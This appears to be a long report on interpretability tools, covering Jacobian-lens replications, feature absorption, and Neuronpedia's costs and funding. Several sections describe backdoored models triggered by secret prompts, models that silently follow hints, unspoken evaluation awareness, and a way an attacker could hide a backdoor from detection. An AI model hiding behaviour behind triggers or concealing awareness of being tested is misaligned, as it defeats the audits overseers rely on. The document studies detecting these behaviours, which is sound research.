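The discovery depended on the choice of model, because the lens can only show single tokens, and one Chinese token can express a phrase that takes several tokens in English. Similar concepts may exist in Claude without appearing in its readouts. Nobody could have found this by browsing Anthropic's stored results. Neuronpedia's lens page now includes Qwen models, so a reader can type an ambiguous line and look for the tokens.

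Others have rebuilt the lens with fewer resources. The programmer behind *JLence* implemented the method from its description, without Anthropic's code, and ran it on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models that have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, runs a lens on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters in the reader's browser.

### Why the lens failed on GPT-2

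A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). For 60 prompts not used in the fitting, they checked how high each lens ranked the token that the model predicted next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the two were one place apart. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43.

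The small number of prompts is unlikely to be the explanation. The first lens used 30 prompts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting on 150 changed almost nothing, and Nanda's team got good results on Qwen with 25. A software error is also unlikely. The tester wrote a new implementation and checked that it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_l was the identity matrix. They also compared the derivatives it computed with the measured effect of changing the activation, and these matched to about one part in a million.

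The measure itself better explains part of the result. Lin and Chanin demonstrate the lens on Neuronpedia with the question "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Qwen answers eight, and the lens's top word is "spiders". A test that rewards finding the model's next token would score this readout lower than "eight", even though "spiders" reveals more and is the kind of word the lens is meant to find.

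The tester also tried a measure closer to Anthropic's claim, checking how well each lens predicted the five tokens after the current one. The Jacobian lens did worse here too, and on GPT-2 medium the gap grew with distance. This test isn't ideal either, because an intermediate concept such as "spider" may never appear in the text. But the lens is meant to find words the model is disposed to output later, so doing much worse at predicting later words is evidence that it works poorly on GPT-2.

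GPT-2 is also an easy model for the logit lens, which fails completely on some others, such as BLOOM and OPT (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so it may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens is supposed to reveal.

A second hobbyist tested GPT-2 medium and got a similar result, along with a possible cause. The average Jacobian amplified a few directions, mostly related to grammar and punctuation, about ten times as much as the rest. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_l improved the scores:

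```
J' = J_l + λ I
```

Most of this improvement was guaranteed, because *J'* approaches a multiple of the identity matrix as λ grows. The normalisation removes differences in scale, so the result approaches the logit lens. Only a score above the logit lens's would show that J_l adds something. At layer 12 the adjusted lens scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275, but this lead is small and parts of the test used as few as 32 samples.

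The GPT-2 results don't contradict what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, but they show that the Jacobian lens isn't necessarily better than the logit lens on a new model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found similarly mixed results on Minerva-7B, a larger open model, when it counted the prompts on which each lens could detect something the model left out of its output. In the early layers, six prompts showed up only with the Jacobian lens and four only with the logit lens, which looks like noise. In the middle layers, the count was four to none. That favours the Jacobian lens, but if each of those four prompts had been equally likely to favour either lens, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of all four favouring the same one.

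### Detecting what a model leaves unsaid

Gurnee and colleagues present the lens as a tool for safety audits, partly because it can reveal that a model represents its situation as a possible test when its output doesn't mention this. To be useful in audits, the lens has to distinguish models or conversations with a hidden property from those without it, and it should do so better than methods that take fewer resources.

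One commenter on Nanda's review tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, with a lens that Neuronpedia fitted. The commenter registered the test in advance and used a model that silently follows hints in its prompts, so the right answers were known. The lens scored 0.746, and a baseline that used only word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690. The lens's lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set for success. Nobody has reviewed this work, which exists only as a comment with links to the data.

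The commenter also ran the lens on control prompts without hints and reported a score of 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659), which they described as chance. If the score is an AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, the whole interval is slightly above chance, so the lens may have been picking up something irrelevant in the controls.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers used the lens to predict when a model would produce a particular marker, reading the activations at the point where the model's reply begins. They scored the same activations with two lists of words, Anthropic's and a longer one:

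| Benchmark | Anthropic's readout (AUROC) | Longer word list (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Median of four benchmarks | 0.531 | 0.717 |

On the fourth benchmark, even the longer list did little better than guessing. The difference between the columns matters on the lens page because the lens returns thousands of ranked words and the reader decides which ones count as a sign of suspicion. A reader who looks for "test" and "fake" and finds neither hasn't ruled out suspicion. But a long enough list will usually match something, so a reader should choose the list before looking.

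### What the average keeps and what it loses

If the J-space contains mainly abstract concepts that last over many tokens, that could reflect how models reason, or it could result from the averaging that the lens uses to select directions.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. They show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction *v* is a product of three factors:

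```
‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)
```

- *a(v)* is the average size of the effect that a small push along *v* has on the output.
- *ρ_τ(v)* is between 0 and 1 and measures how steady the effect is from one later token to the next. A document's topic scores high, and something that changes with every word, such as the part of speech, scores low.
- *ρ_c(v)* is also between 0 and 1 and measures whether the effect is the same in different contexts.

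A direction might push the output far one way in half of all contexts and equally far the other way in the rest. The average size of its effect would be large, but *ρ_c* would be 0, and the lens couldn't detect it. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins by declaring an "opposite day", after which the model has to treat every concept differently.

This explains some of Anthropic's findings without a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space accounts for a small part of the variation in activations, less than 10% in any layer according to Dehaene and colleagues. Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions selected by averaging can account for any share of the variation, so the small share is little evidence for or against a workspace. They remain agnostic about whether the model has one. Their theory also explains less about the swaps and removals, which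 test whether the model uses the directions after the lens has selected them.

Ostrow and colleagues worked from the paper's formula and tested the theory on a toy transformer. They also measured Jacobians in four open models and found that the average can look unlike any individual Jacobian.

Several teams have tried to improve the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes using only the pairs of positions where the Jacobian is largest, on the grounds that the other pairs mainly add noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a variant that produces fewer incoherent words in the early layers. Removing the variant's directions also has more effect on the model. Its advantage grows with model size.

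Neuronpedia announced the J++ lens as a "Better Jacobian Lens" on 15 October 2026. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain how Ayonrinde and Lindsey, who developed it, changed the fitting:

1. They sort each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar ones.
2. They average the Jacobian separately within each cluster, using a modified backward pass that stops noise from building up.
3. They combine the eight averages with weights, some of which can be negative:

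```
J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈
```

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights so that the lens finds the hidden intermediate step in a set of practice questions. One question asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and the lens should show the heart. The lens still has one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use than the original. But a good score on similar questions is now weak evidence, because they used such questions to fit the lens.

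Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained Qwen3.5 4B to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared each altered model's weights with the original's, extracted the directions that had changed most and used each lens to translate them into words. A lens does well if a word for the hidden behaviour ranks near the top.

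The J++ lens put such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and ranked it higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The original Jacobian lens gave a better typical rank than the logit lens in 10 settings, but it seldom helped with all the layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

When Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the lenses to differences in activations instead of weights, the results were mixed. For ordinary backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities did as well as any method that used a lens. Combining weight differences with the J++ lens was most useful for backdoors trained to leave no trace on normal prompts. An attacker could still hide a backdoor from this method by rearranging the model's units. The test also required knowing the target word in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't.

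### Errors in shared lenses

Most people who use the lens will download a fitted one. Neuronpedia had published lenses for 36 models by 10 July. Sharing them saves users from fitting their own, but it can also spread mistakes.

*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama. The researchers noticed that the Gemma lens came from the base model, while they were studying the instruction-trained version. Gurnee and colleagues had found that instruction training changes the contents of the J-space, so the researchers fitted a new lens on the instruction-trained version with 100 text sequences and kept the base-model lens as a secondary check. Someone who had only typed prompts into a web page might not have noticed the difference.

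*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* documents another easy mistake. "Layer 10" can mean the activation that enters the tenth block or the one that leaves it, and Anthropic's code uses the one that leaves. A lens fitted on the wrong one had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens, close enough to be mistaken for random variation. Testing the slopes directly, as the GPT-2 tester did, is therefore a stronger check than comparing a new lens with a published one. According to the notes, the slopes run to layer 30 of 32, so the late layer in the formula isn't the last one.

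People who publish lenses can make such errors easier to find. *jspace lenses*, a set of lenses for five open models, lists each model's exact version and the number of prompts, and includes the raw evaluation results.

Swaps on the web page need the same care. Lin and Chanin found it easy to push smaller models too far, and had to swap fewer layers to get "the desired result". Adjusting the layers until a swap works has the same problem as trying several steering strengths until the answer changes. It would be better to choose the layers on one set of prompts and count successes on another.

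The table lists what each check of the lens relied on.

| Check | Models | Material used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's review | Qwen 3.6 27B | Draft paper, own fit | Core claims reproduced, new tokens found |
| *JLence* | Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 | Description of the method | Lens rebuilt from scratch |
| Beginner's comparison | GPT-2 small and medium | Own code, checked against Anthropic's | Logit lens better at 33 of 34 layers |
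| Commenter's detector test | Qwen2.5 7B | Neuronpedia's fitted lens | Lead over word counts too small |
| Ostrow and colleagues | Toy transformer, four open models | The paper's formula | The average favours steady, consistent directions |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | Own fit modelled on Anthropic's code, published J++ lens | J++ better than the logit lens on weights in 12 of 12 settings |
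| *Silent Dissent* | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Neuronpedia's fitted lenses, one refit | Mismatched Gemma lens replaced |

None of these checks relied on the web page, because it handles one prompt at a time and each check needed many prompts or a comparison with another method. The page is better for deciding what to test. For example, a reader who sees "spiders" on the Qwen page might wonder how often such words appear, but would need the fitted lens and some code to find out.

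### The emotion-concepts replication

Outsiders have also tried to reproduce Anthropic's paper by Sofroniew and colleagues on how Claude represents emotion concepts. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced a draft replication by Zach Goldfine on six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Dehaene and colleagues cite the original paper as evidence that the intensity of emotions in Claude varies continuously.

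Goldfine, who was then teaching himself interpretability with an online course, also built the software for the replication. A user asks an AI coding agent to replicate a paper on a particular model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results to a shared repository in a standard form. The software can run on a MacBook.

The replication needed only models that anyone can download and the paper's description of the method. Six models from three developers test generality better than one model would. If the same patterns appear in all six, they aren't peculiar to Claude. The claim about Claude could still be true if they don't appear, because the models might be too small or the agent might have misread the method.

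Automatic replications also need checking. Lin and colleagues still hoped to see the software's replications compared with ones done by people, which would show how often the agent gets a method wrong. Until that comparison is done, a reader can treat a successful replication as encouraging but should check the code behind a failed one before drawing a conclusion.

### Feature absorption

In 2024, David Chanin and others found a fault in SAEs by studying the ones Google had released for Gemma 2. They looked at features that seem to stand for the first letter of a word. A feature for "begins with S" would fire on most such words but not on a few, such as "short". They called this feature absorption, because a narrower feature for the particular word had taken over the information about its first letter.

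The sparsity penalty encourages a general feature to miss specific words. In a made-up example, "begins with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "short" is (0, 1). The activation on "short" is (1, 1), and on other words beginning with S it is (1, 0). An SAE with these two features needs both at 1 to reconstruct "short", for a penalty of 2λ. If the second feature instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct "short" alone with an activation of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. With the newer kind of penalty, which counts active features, it falls from 2λ to λ. Both versions reconstruct "short" equally well, so training favours the one in which the "begins with S" feature misses it.

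A feature page can't show which words a feature misses. The page for "begins with S" shows only passages on which the feature fires, and all of them fit the label. On a live page, a reader could type "short" and see that the feature doesn't fire, but would first need a reason to suspect that word.

Chanin and his collaborators needed another source of truth, so they trained simple classifiers to read a word's first letter from Gemma's activations. They then looked for words on which the classifier succeeded but the SAE's letter feature didn't activate. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't fix these failures.

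Absorption especially weakens claims that a model isn't representing a concept. If a deception feature doesn't activate on a text, a narrower feature may be representing deception instead. Similarly, a concept's absence from an attribution graph or a lens readout doesn't prove that the model isn't representing it.

### Which claims need which kind of access

The table gives the lowest of the three levels of access that can test each kind of claim.

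| Kind of claim | Example | Lowest level of access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | On a counting prompt, the lens shows "halfway" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stored pages | Whether the prompt is typical |
| Label | A GPT-2 feature stands for the colour red | Live tool | Words on which nobody thought to test it |
| Cause | Gemma reaches "Austin" by way of Texas | Live tool with interventions | Other routes to the same answer |
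| Generality | The Jacobian lens reads middle layers better than the logit lens | Code, weights and many prompts | Closed models, and open ones nobody has tried |
| Completeness | A set of features captures every word that begins with S | Code, weights, data and a second method | Anything that both methods miss |

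## What hosting and upkeep cost, and who pays

Neuronpedia is a good guide to what these interactive tools cost because it runs most of the live ones described so far and its founder once published a budget for it. A host has four kinds of costs: computing the pages once, storing them, running models for visitors, and paying the people who build and repair the site.

### The request for $250,000

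On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Lin asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. His budget appears in *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, and the table converts its figures to yearly amounts.

| Item | Per year | Share of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 | 36% |
| Servers and databases ($3,000–5,000 a month) | $36,000–60,000 | 14–24% |
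| Contractors and other help ($3,000 a month) | $36,000 | 14% |
| Lin's living costs ($5,000–7,000 a month) | $60,000–84,000 | 24–34% |

Lin's pay includes both taxes and living costs, so one engineer accounted for 60% to 70% of the request. The tax estimate may be too high, because it is 36% of the whole sum, including the money for servers and contractors, and self-employed people in the US can usually deduct those expenses. Lin thought the estimate might be too low.

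Austin Chen, a Manifund grantmaker and one of Neuronpedia's first donors, estimated that three to four weeks of engineering of the same quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the market, or about $130,000 to $350,000 a year. Lin was asking for $150,000 to $174,000 before tax, in the lower part of that range.

Neuronpedia's costs have probably changed a lot since Lin wrote his funding request. At the time, the site had data only for GPT-2 Small, which can run on ordinary processors. He wanted to add GPT-2 XL, but it needs a GPU, and he expected that to get expensive quickly. He described $250,000 as close to the minimum for keeping the site running and $500,000 as better, because he was doing all the programming, design, support and fundraising himself and working more than 70 hours a week.

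The dates in the request also conflict. Lin asked for money for February 2023 to February 2024, but he didn't start Neuronpedia until summer 2023. He wrote that earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024 and that he was paying the bills himself, so he probably meant the year starting in February 2024. He later closed the page because the request no longer reflected the site's situation. The later grants described below have no published budget.

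### Computing the pages once

Most of what a host spends on a feature page goes to making it. Decode Research planned 40 million labeled pages for the first Gemma Scope, according to its Manifund application for money to finish them. It expected to spend the whole grant on computing, and thought the work would fail only if something very unusual happened, such as a tenfold rise in computing prices. By EleutherAI's 2024 estimate, labeling 40 million features would cost about $35,000 with the cheapest method.

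Making the pages is a one-off cost only if the first attempt works. Neuronpedia's team had to make the pages for OpenAI's Python model twice. Once a page is right, every visitor can use it without repeating the computation. Microscope's pictures, for example, would have taken each visitor hours of GPU time to make.

### Storing pages and keeping a model loaded

In March 2025, Neuronpedia's public data totaled more than 4 TB. Cloud prices vary between providers and change often, so the comparison below assumes round prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and $2 per hour for a GPU.

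```
storage:  4,000 GB  × $0.02 =    $80 a month
one GPU:  730 hours × $2.00 = $1,460 a month
```

At these prices, keeping one GPU running costs about 18 times as much as storing all the site's data. Even if storage cost twice as much and the GPU half as much, the GPU would still cost more than four times as much as storage. The two would cost the same only if the site had 73 TB of data.

The data covered more than 60 million features and similar objects, at about 67 kilobytes each. At that size, storing a million feature pages would cost about $1.33 a month, which helps explain why a company can afford to publish stored pages for a closed model and leave them online for years.

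The actual storage bill is higher because visitors search the data, which requires a database on a server that runs all the time. Cloud companies also usually charge for data that leaves their servers. At an assumed 9 cents a gigabyte, each complete download of the 4 TB would cost the host $360, as much as four and a half months of storage.

A live tool has to keep the model in a GPU's memory whether or not anyone is using it, with room left for the visitor's text and any dictionaries. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 Small takes up about 0.25 GB, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB and Llama 70B takes up 140 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so Llama 70B needs at least two, which cost $2,920 a month at the assumed price.

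Renting a GPU for each of the 40 models that Neuronpedia listed in autumn 2026 would cost about $700,000 a year, nearly three times what Lin had asked for. This is a rough estimate, since small models can share a GPU and the largest need several. Because of this cost, a host has to choose which models to keep loaded, so a model may have feature pages but no live tests.

### How costs grow with the size of the model

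Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes preparing an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company recorded one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, eight times as much as all of Neuronpedia's data in March 2025.

Goodfire stored the full activation vector for every token because an SAE is trained on these vectors. Neuronpedia stores the results of the analysis, mostly a small set of passages for each feature. Once Goodfire had trained its SAE, it could have deleted the 33 TB of vectors and recorded them again if necessary.

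Larger models produce more data because their SAEs need more training tokens and their activation vectors are longer. Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE for a small model, while Kimi needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. A GPT-2 Small vector has 768 numbers and takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, while a Kimi vector takes up about 11 kilobytes even after compression. Recording one layer of GPT-2 Small on 30 million tokens would fill about 46 GB, about 1/700 the size of Goodfire's recording. Recording 60 layers of Kimi would fill about 2,000 TB, which would cost $40,000 a month to store at the assumed price.

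The computing cost depends heavily on engineering. At 100 tokens a second, processing 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs and finished in about six hours with ten such machines, using about 480 GPU-hours, or $960 at $2 per GPU-hour. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware, which would cost about $27,000 at the same rate.

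Goodfire got this speed by modifying SGLang, an open-source inference server (a program that runs a model for many users at once). Such programs are fast partly because they process several texts in one batch, cut long texts into chunks and split the model across several GPUs. This makes activations harder to record, because the program has to work out afterwards which activation vector belongs to which word of which text. Copying the vectors out of the GPU can also delay the model, so Goodfire first copied them to a spare area of GPU memory, and a separate process then moved them to main memory and on to disk.

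Storing the 33 TB of vectors would cost about $660 a month, so after six weeks it would have cost more than recording them again. At Goodfire's speed, one machine could run the 122 million tokens behind the drift feature's page through Kimi in about two and a half hours, for about $39. This estimate covers one layer and leaves out finding the top passages for each feature and labelling them.

This speed applies only to reading. A model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it must write new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Testing a feature on a sentence requires only reading. Steering and chat also require writing, which is much slower per token, so they use more GPU time.

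### What interp-engine changed

Neuronpedia has the same engineering problem as Goodfire, but must also respond while visitors wait. Lin's interp-engine, released in August 2026, is built on vLLM, another open-source inference server. Lin says ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, while interp-engine can read and change activations at 34 points in a model.

In Lin's own benchmarks, interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Throughput is the amount of work a server completes in a given time. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine produced the same output in about a seventh of the time. Throughput can improve much more than one visitor's waiting time because a good server handles many requests together, so the 40-fold figure is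 more relevant to the host's costs and the sevenfold figure to the visitor.

Lin writes that the extra speed allows Neuronpedia to raise its rate limits, host larger models and accept longer texts in each tool. He doesn't give the new limits or say whether the site's GPU bill went down.

Whether faster software saves money depends on how busy the GPU is. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds and the GPU handles one at a time. It can serve at most 87,600 requests a month, at 1.7 cents each. Software seven times faster could cut the cost to about a quarter of a cent. But if only 8,760 requests arrive, each costs 17 cents with either program, because the host also pays for idle hours. A popular site benefits much more than a live tool that accompanies a single paper.

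People who run their own tools can use interp-engine's calculator to find the smallest GPU that fits a given model. In Lin's example, the user picks Qwen 3.6 27B, the points to read, and the fastest mode, which uses more memory. The calculator then estimates how many requests the GPU can handle at once. Choosing a smaller GPU is one way to reduce the cost of idle time.

### Sharing one copy of a large model

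The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) reduces idle time by having many researchers share the same GPUs. It is a project led from Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on its servers, and researchers use them through NNsight, a Python library:

1. The researcher writes code on their own computer that names the activations to read or change.
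2. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's text and carries out the operations at the right layers.
4. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher asked for.

If ten groups each kept their own Llama 70B running on two GPUs, they would pay $29,200 a month in total at the assumed price, while one shared copy would cost $2,920. A group could also rent GPUs by the hour and switch them off between uses, but it would have to reload 140 GB of weights each time.

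NDIF lets researchers design their own experiments, while Neuronpedia's visitors can only use the functions its team has built. But NDIF requires programming, so it is better suited to running a test on hundreds of prompts than to trying one sentence. Both services depend on the host to keep a model available, and researchers who share a server may have to wait.

### Upkeep

Much of the upkeep comes from new models and methods. Models differ in how they arrange their layers, so tools often need special code for each model. The 34 points in interp-engine are meant partly to give the same location the same name in every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin also plans to periodically compare interp-engine's outputs with those of other programs again, because an update can introduce errors.

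New methods also bring new kinds of data. When Neuronpedia added AxBench, it needed a way to browse and search "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features. According to Lin, the site's database schema, which defines what the site stores and how the parts relate, was changing significantly from week to week before March 2025. Developers can manage this on a single site by changing everything together, but anyone who runs a copy may find that new code doesn't work with their old data.

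The team therefore put most major changes on hold for two months in early 2025 to reorganise the code, document it and deal with security before release. If the site cost about $250,000 a year, as in Lin's request, those two months cost about $42,000. Researchers also had to wait longer for new functions. Lin thought the work was worthwhile because the team had become a bottleneck. Each collaboration took up its engineers' time, and the team had to check the result with the researchers.

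Opening the code also created new work. Lin promised to be more careful with schema changes and to document them better so that other people's copies would keep working. He expected his team to do most of the work on collaborations in the near term, because outsiders didn't know the code. He considered poor documentation and structure the biggest risk of the release. The team also still had to add automated tests and a reliable way to retry failed uploads.

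Old pages need less attention, but their contents become outdated. In autumn 2026, Neuronpedia still had a page for a feature from Joseph Bloom's first SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2B, a model no longer on its main list. The page still works as a reference for the feature, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its label, "information related to grant funding and research investments", and nobody has replaced it, although OpenAI has long since released better models.

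The site also depends on a few people. In early 2024, Lin worked alone except for his collaboration with Bloom, and by the time of the Gemma Scope application, Decode Research consisted of Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges. After Tigges left, Nanda described him in a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* as the main person there with a research background, and was glad that Chanin was getting involved. When one person leaves, a team this small can lose a whole area of expertise that money for servers doesn't replace.

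### Whether the older tools still work

Microscope cost little to keep online because it only showed stored results. Someone at OpenAI still had to maintain it, and Olah, one of its makers, left the company. It is uncertain whether the site still works and has all its pictures, but readers can remake any missing ones from the public models.

OpenAI used software called Lucid and had a copy of it on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, OpenAI created the copy in February 2019, and its last change dates from ten days before that. The copy had therefore not been updated by September 2024, when the index last checked it. The original Lucid project may have continued to change after the copy was made.

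Lucid's notebooks, which combine text with code that readers can run, may also have stopped working. They were written for the first version of Google's TensorFlow library, and the second version handles many operations differently, so readers will probably need to install old software or rewrite parts of the code.

The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's 2023 viewer for GPT-2's neurons. Early on, one user reported that the demonstration notebooks didn't work at all, and that the code fetched neuron data from a Microsoft server without showing how OpenAI had obtained it. If OpenAI removes the data from that server, people who have only the code won't be able to recover the labels.

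Neuronpedia also hosts some of this material, but only for GPT-2 Small. Its list of models doesn't include GPT-2 XL, the subject of OpenAI's paper, so readers who need the GPT-2 XL labels may want to download them in case they go offline.

### Who pays

Neuronpedia's funding has come from many sources, mostly charitable funds concerned with AI safety. Neuronpedia names Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund), Anthropic and Manifund as supporters, along with "others", but gives no amounts. Some amounts are available elsewhere:

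| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 | Reward for the first version of the game |
| A funder Lin's page calls "EV" | $25,000 | Neuronpedia, early on |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $133,000 | General support of Decode Research |
| Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 | SAELens and other Decode projects |

The known grant amounts add up to $167,300, about two thirds of what Lin requested for a single year. Neuronpedia has been running for more than three years, so most of its money has probably come from grants of unknown size or from Lin himself. The last grant in the table may also have gone mainly to SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs.

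The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains how the fund decided on the largest of these grants. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve advisers estimated how useful extra money would be to each applicant, and the fund calculated the grants from their estimates. The six advisers in its main track recommended $86,000 for Decode Research, and the average of all the advisers' estimates added $47,000. The total was 0.7% of the $19 million recommended in the round. Decode Research doesn't appear in the fund's list of grants for the 2025 or 2026 rounds, but it is unclear whether it applied.

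The Long-Term Future Fund began supporting Neuronpedia in 2024, while Lin was paying the bills himself. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that the fund made 141 grants in those 11 months, averaging about $38,000, or 15% of what Lin requested. It gave another project $99,330 for one year to pay the equivalent of 1.25 staff to maintain websites for people working on AI safety. Some of the fund's managers supported that grant, arguing that good infrastructure helps many people in ways that are hard to see, while others worried that the team was taking on too much with about 15 projects.

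In the same report, Zhang and colleagues announced that the fund would become somewhat stricter about interpretability grants because the field could now get money elsewhere. The fund's standard for grants had also varied with its cash supply and was highest around September 2023. This kind of funding suits a website with monthly bills poorly, because a one-year grant can end when the funder is short of money.

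The funding is also less secure than the number of funders suggests. Open Philanthropy matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund two to one for a time, although the two had distanced themselves from each other since August 2023. Most of these funders care about reducing risks from AI, so a change of priorities in that small community could affect several of them at once. Ordinary users contribute very little. *Decode*, a page on the donation site Every.org, accepts gifts through Ashgro, a charity that receives money on the project's behalf. The page names only one donor, Chanin, who also works on the tools.

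### One host for many papers

By autumn 2026, Neuronpedia's front page listed about 35 releases by companies, universities and individuals. If the site went offline, readers would lose access to the feature pages and live tools for all of them. An error in the site's software could also affect many results, so agreement between two papers that use activations from Neuronpedia isn't fully independent evidence.

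Anthropic's support raises a different concern, because Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's work prominently. Five of the nine releases that the site marks as "featured" come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and two come from Google DeepMind. A host chooses which methods to build tools for, what the default settings are and which comparisons are easy to make. For example, a page that offered steering without an easy way to compare it with a random direction would make weak results look stronger.

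This selection has innocent explanations. Anthropic has published several methods that benefit from an interactive page, and its researchers provide code for open-weight models. Neuronpedia also hosts material unfavourable to popular methods, including the concepts from AxBench, where SAEs did badly. The commenter who found the Jacobian lens little better than word counts used a lens that Neuronpedia had fitted, so the site has helped people dispute Anthropic's claims as well as confirm them.

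A small host can become cautious about a laboratory whose work it depends on, even if the laboratory doesn't pay it. When Chen complained that the Gemma Scope application had few details, Lin replied that he had been worried about revealing things Google DeepMind might want kept private. He then decided that there was no reason for secrecy because the project was already public, and added the details. Nanda, whose team made Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. His Manifund profile lists no donation with that title, so it is unclear who paid in the end.

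Readers could judge the risk more easily if Neuronpedia published how much each funder gives. The site could do without Anthropic's money if it made up 5% of the budget, but if it made up half, the site would find it much harder to publish something that embarrassed the company.

### What would survive if Neuronpedia closed

*Decode* describes its code and data as released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse them, even commercially. They should therefore survive if someone makes a copy before the originals disappear. The licence doesn't cover the models, which have their own terms.

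Copying the data is practical because 4 TB fits on a single hard drive. Neuronpedia has export tools and a public collection of datasets that other people can load into their own copies of the site. But the collection is on servers that Neuronpedia pays for, so it could disappear along with the site. A complete copy at a university library or archive would be better protection, and keeping it online would cost about $80 a month at the assumed price.

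Self-hosting can bring back the live tools as well as the pages. Anyone running a copy of Neuronpedia can replace the part that runs the model with their own, as long as it accepts the same requests. An ordinary computer can run GPT-2 Small. For Llama 70B, the new host would have to pay for GPUs, and someone would have to maintain the software. Lin also provides a demonstration setup for trying out the code, but it won't work without Neuronpedia's own servers.

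Static copies are the cheapest protection against losing a tool's content, and they need the least maintenance. Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, need only a browser and a place to store the files. A static copy of a feature page preserves the evidence the authors saw, including the top passages and the label at the time. Testing the feature on new text still requires the model and the dictionary.

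None of these measures keeps the links in published papers working. If neuronpedia.org closes, links to its feature pages will break, even if someone else hosts a perfect copy at another address. Authors can guard against this by also giving the model's exact version, the name of the dictionary file, the layer and the feature's number, so that readers can find the same feature in any copy or rebuild the page from the released weights.
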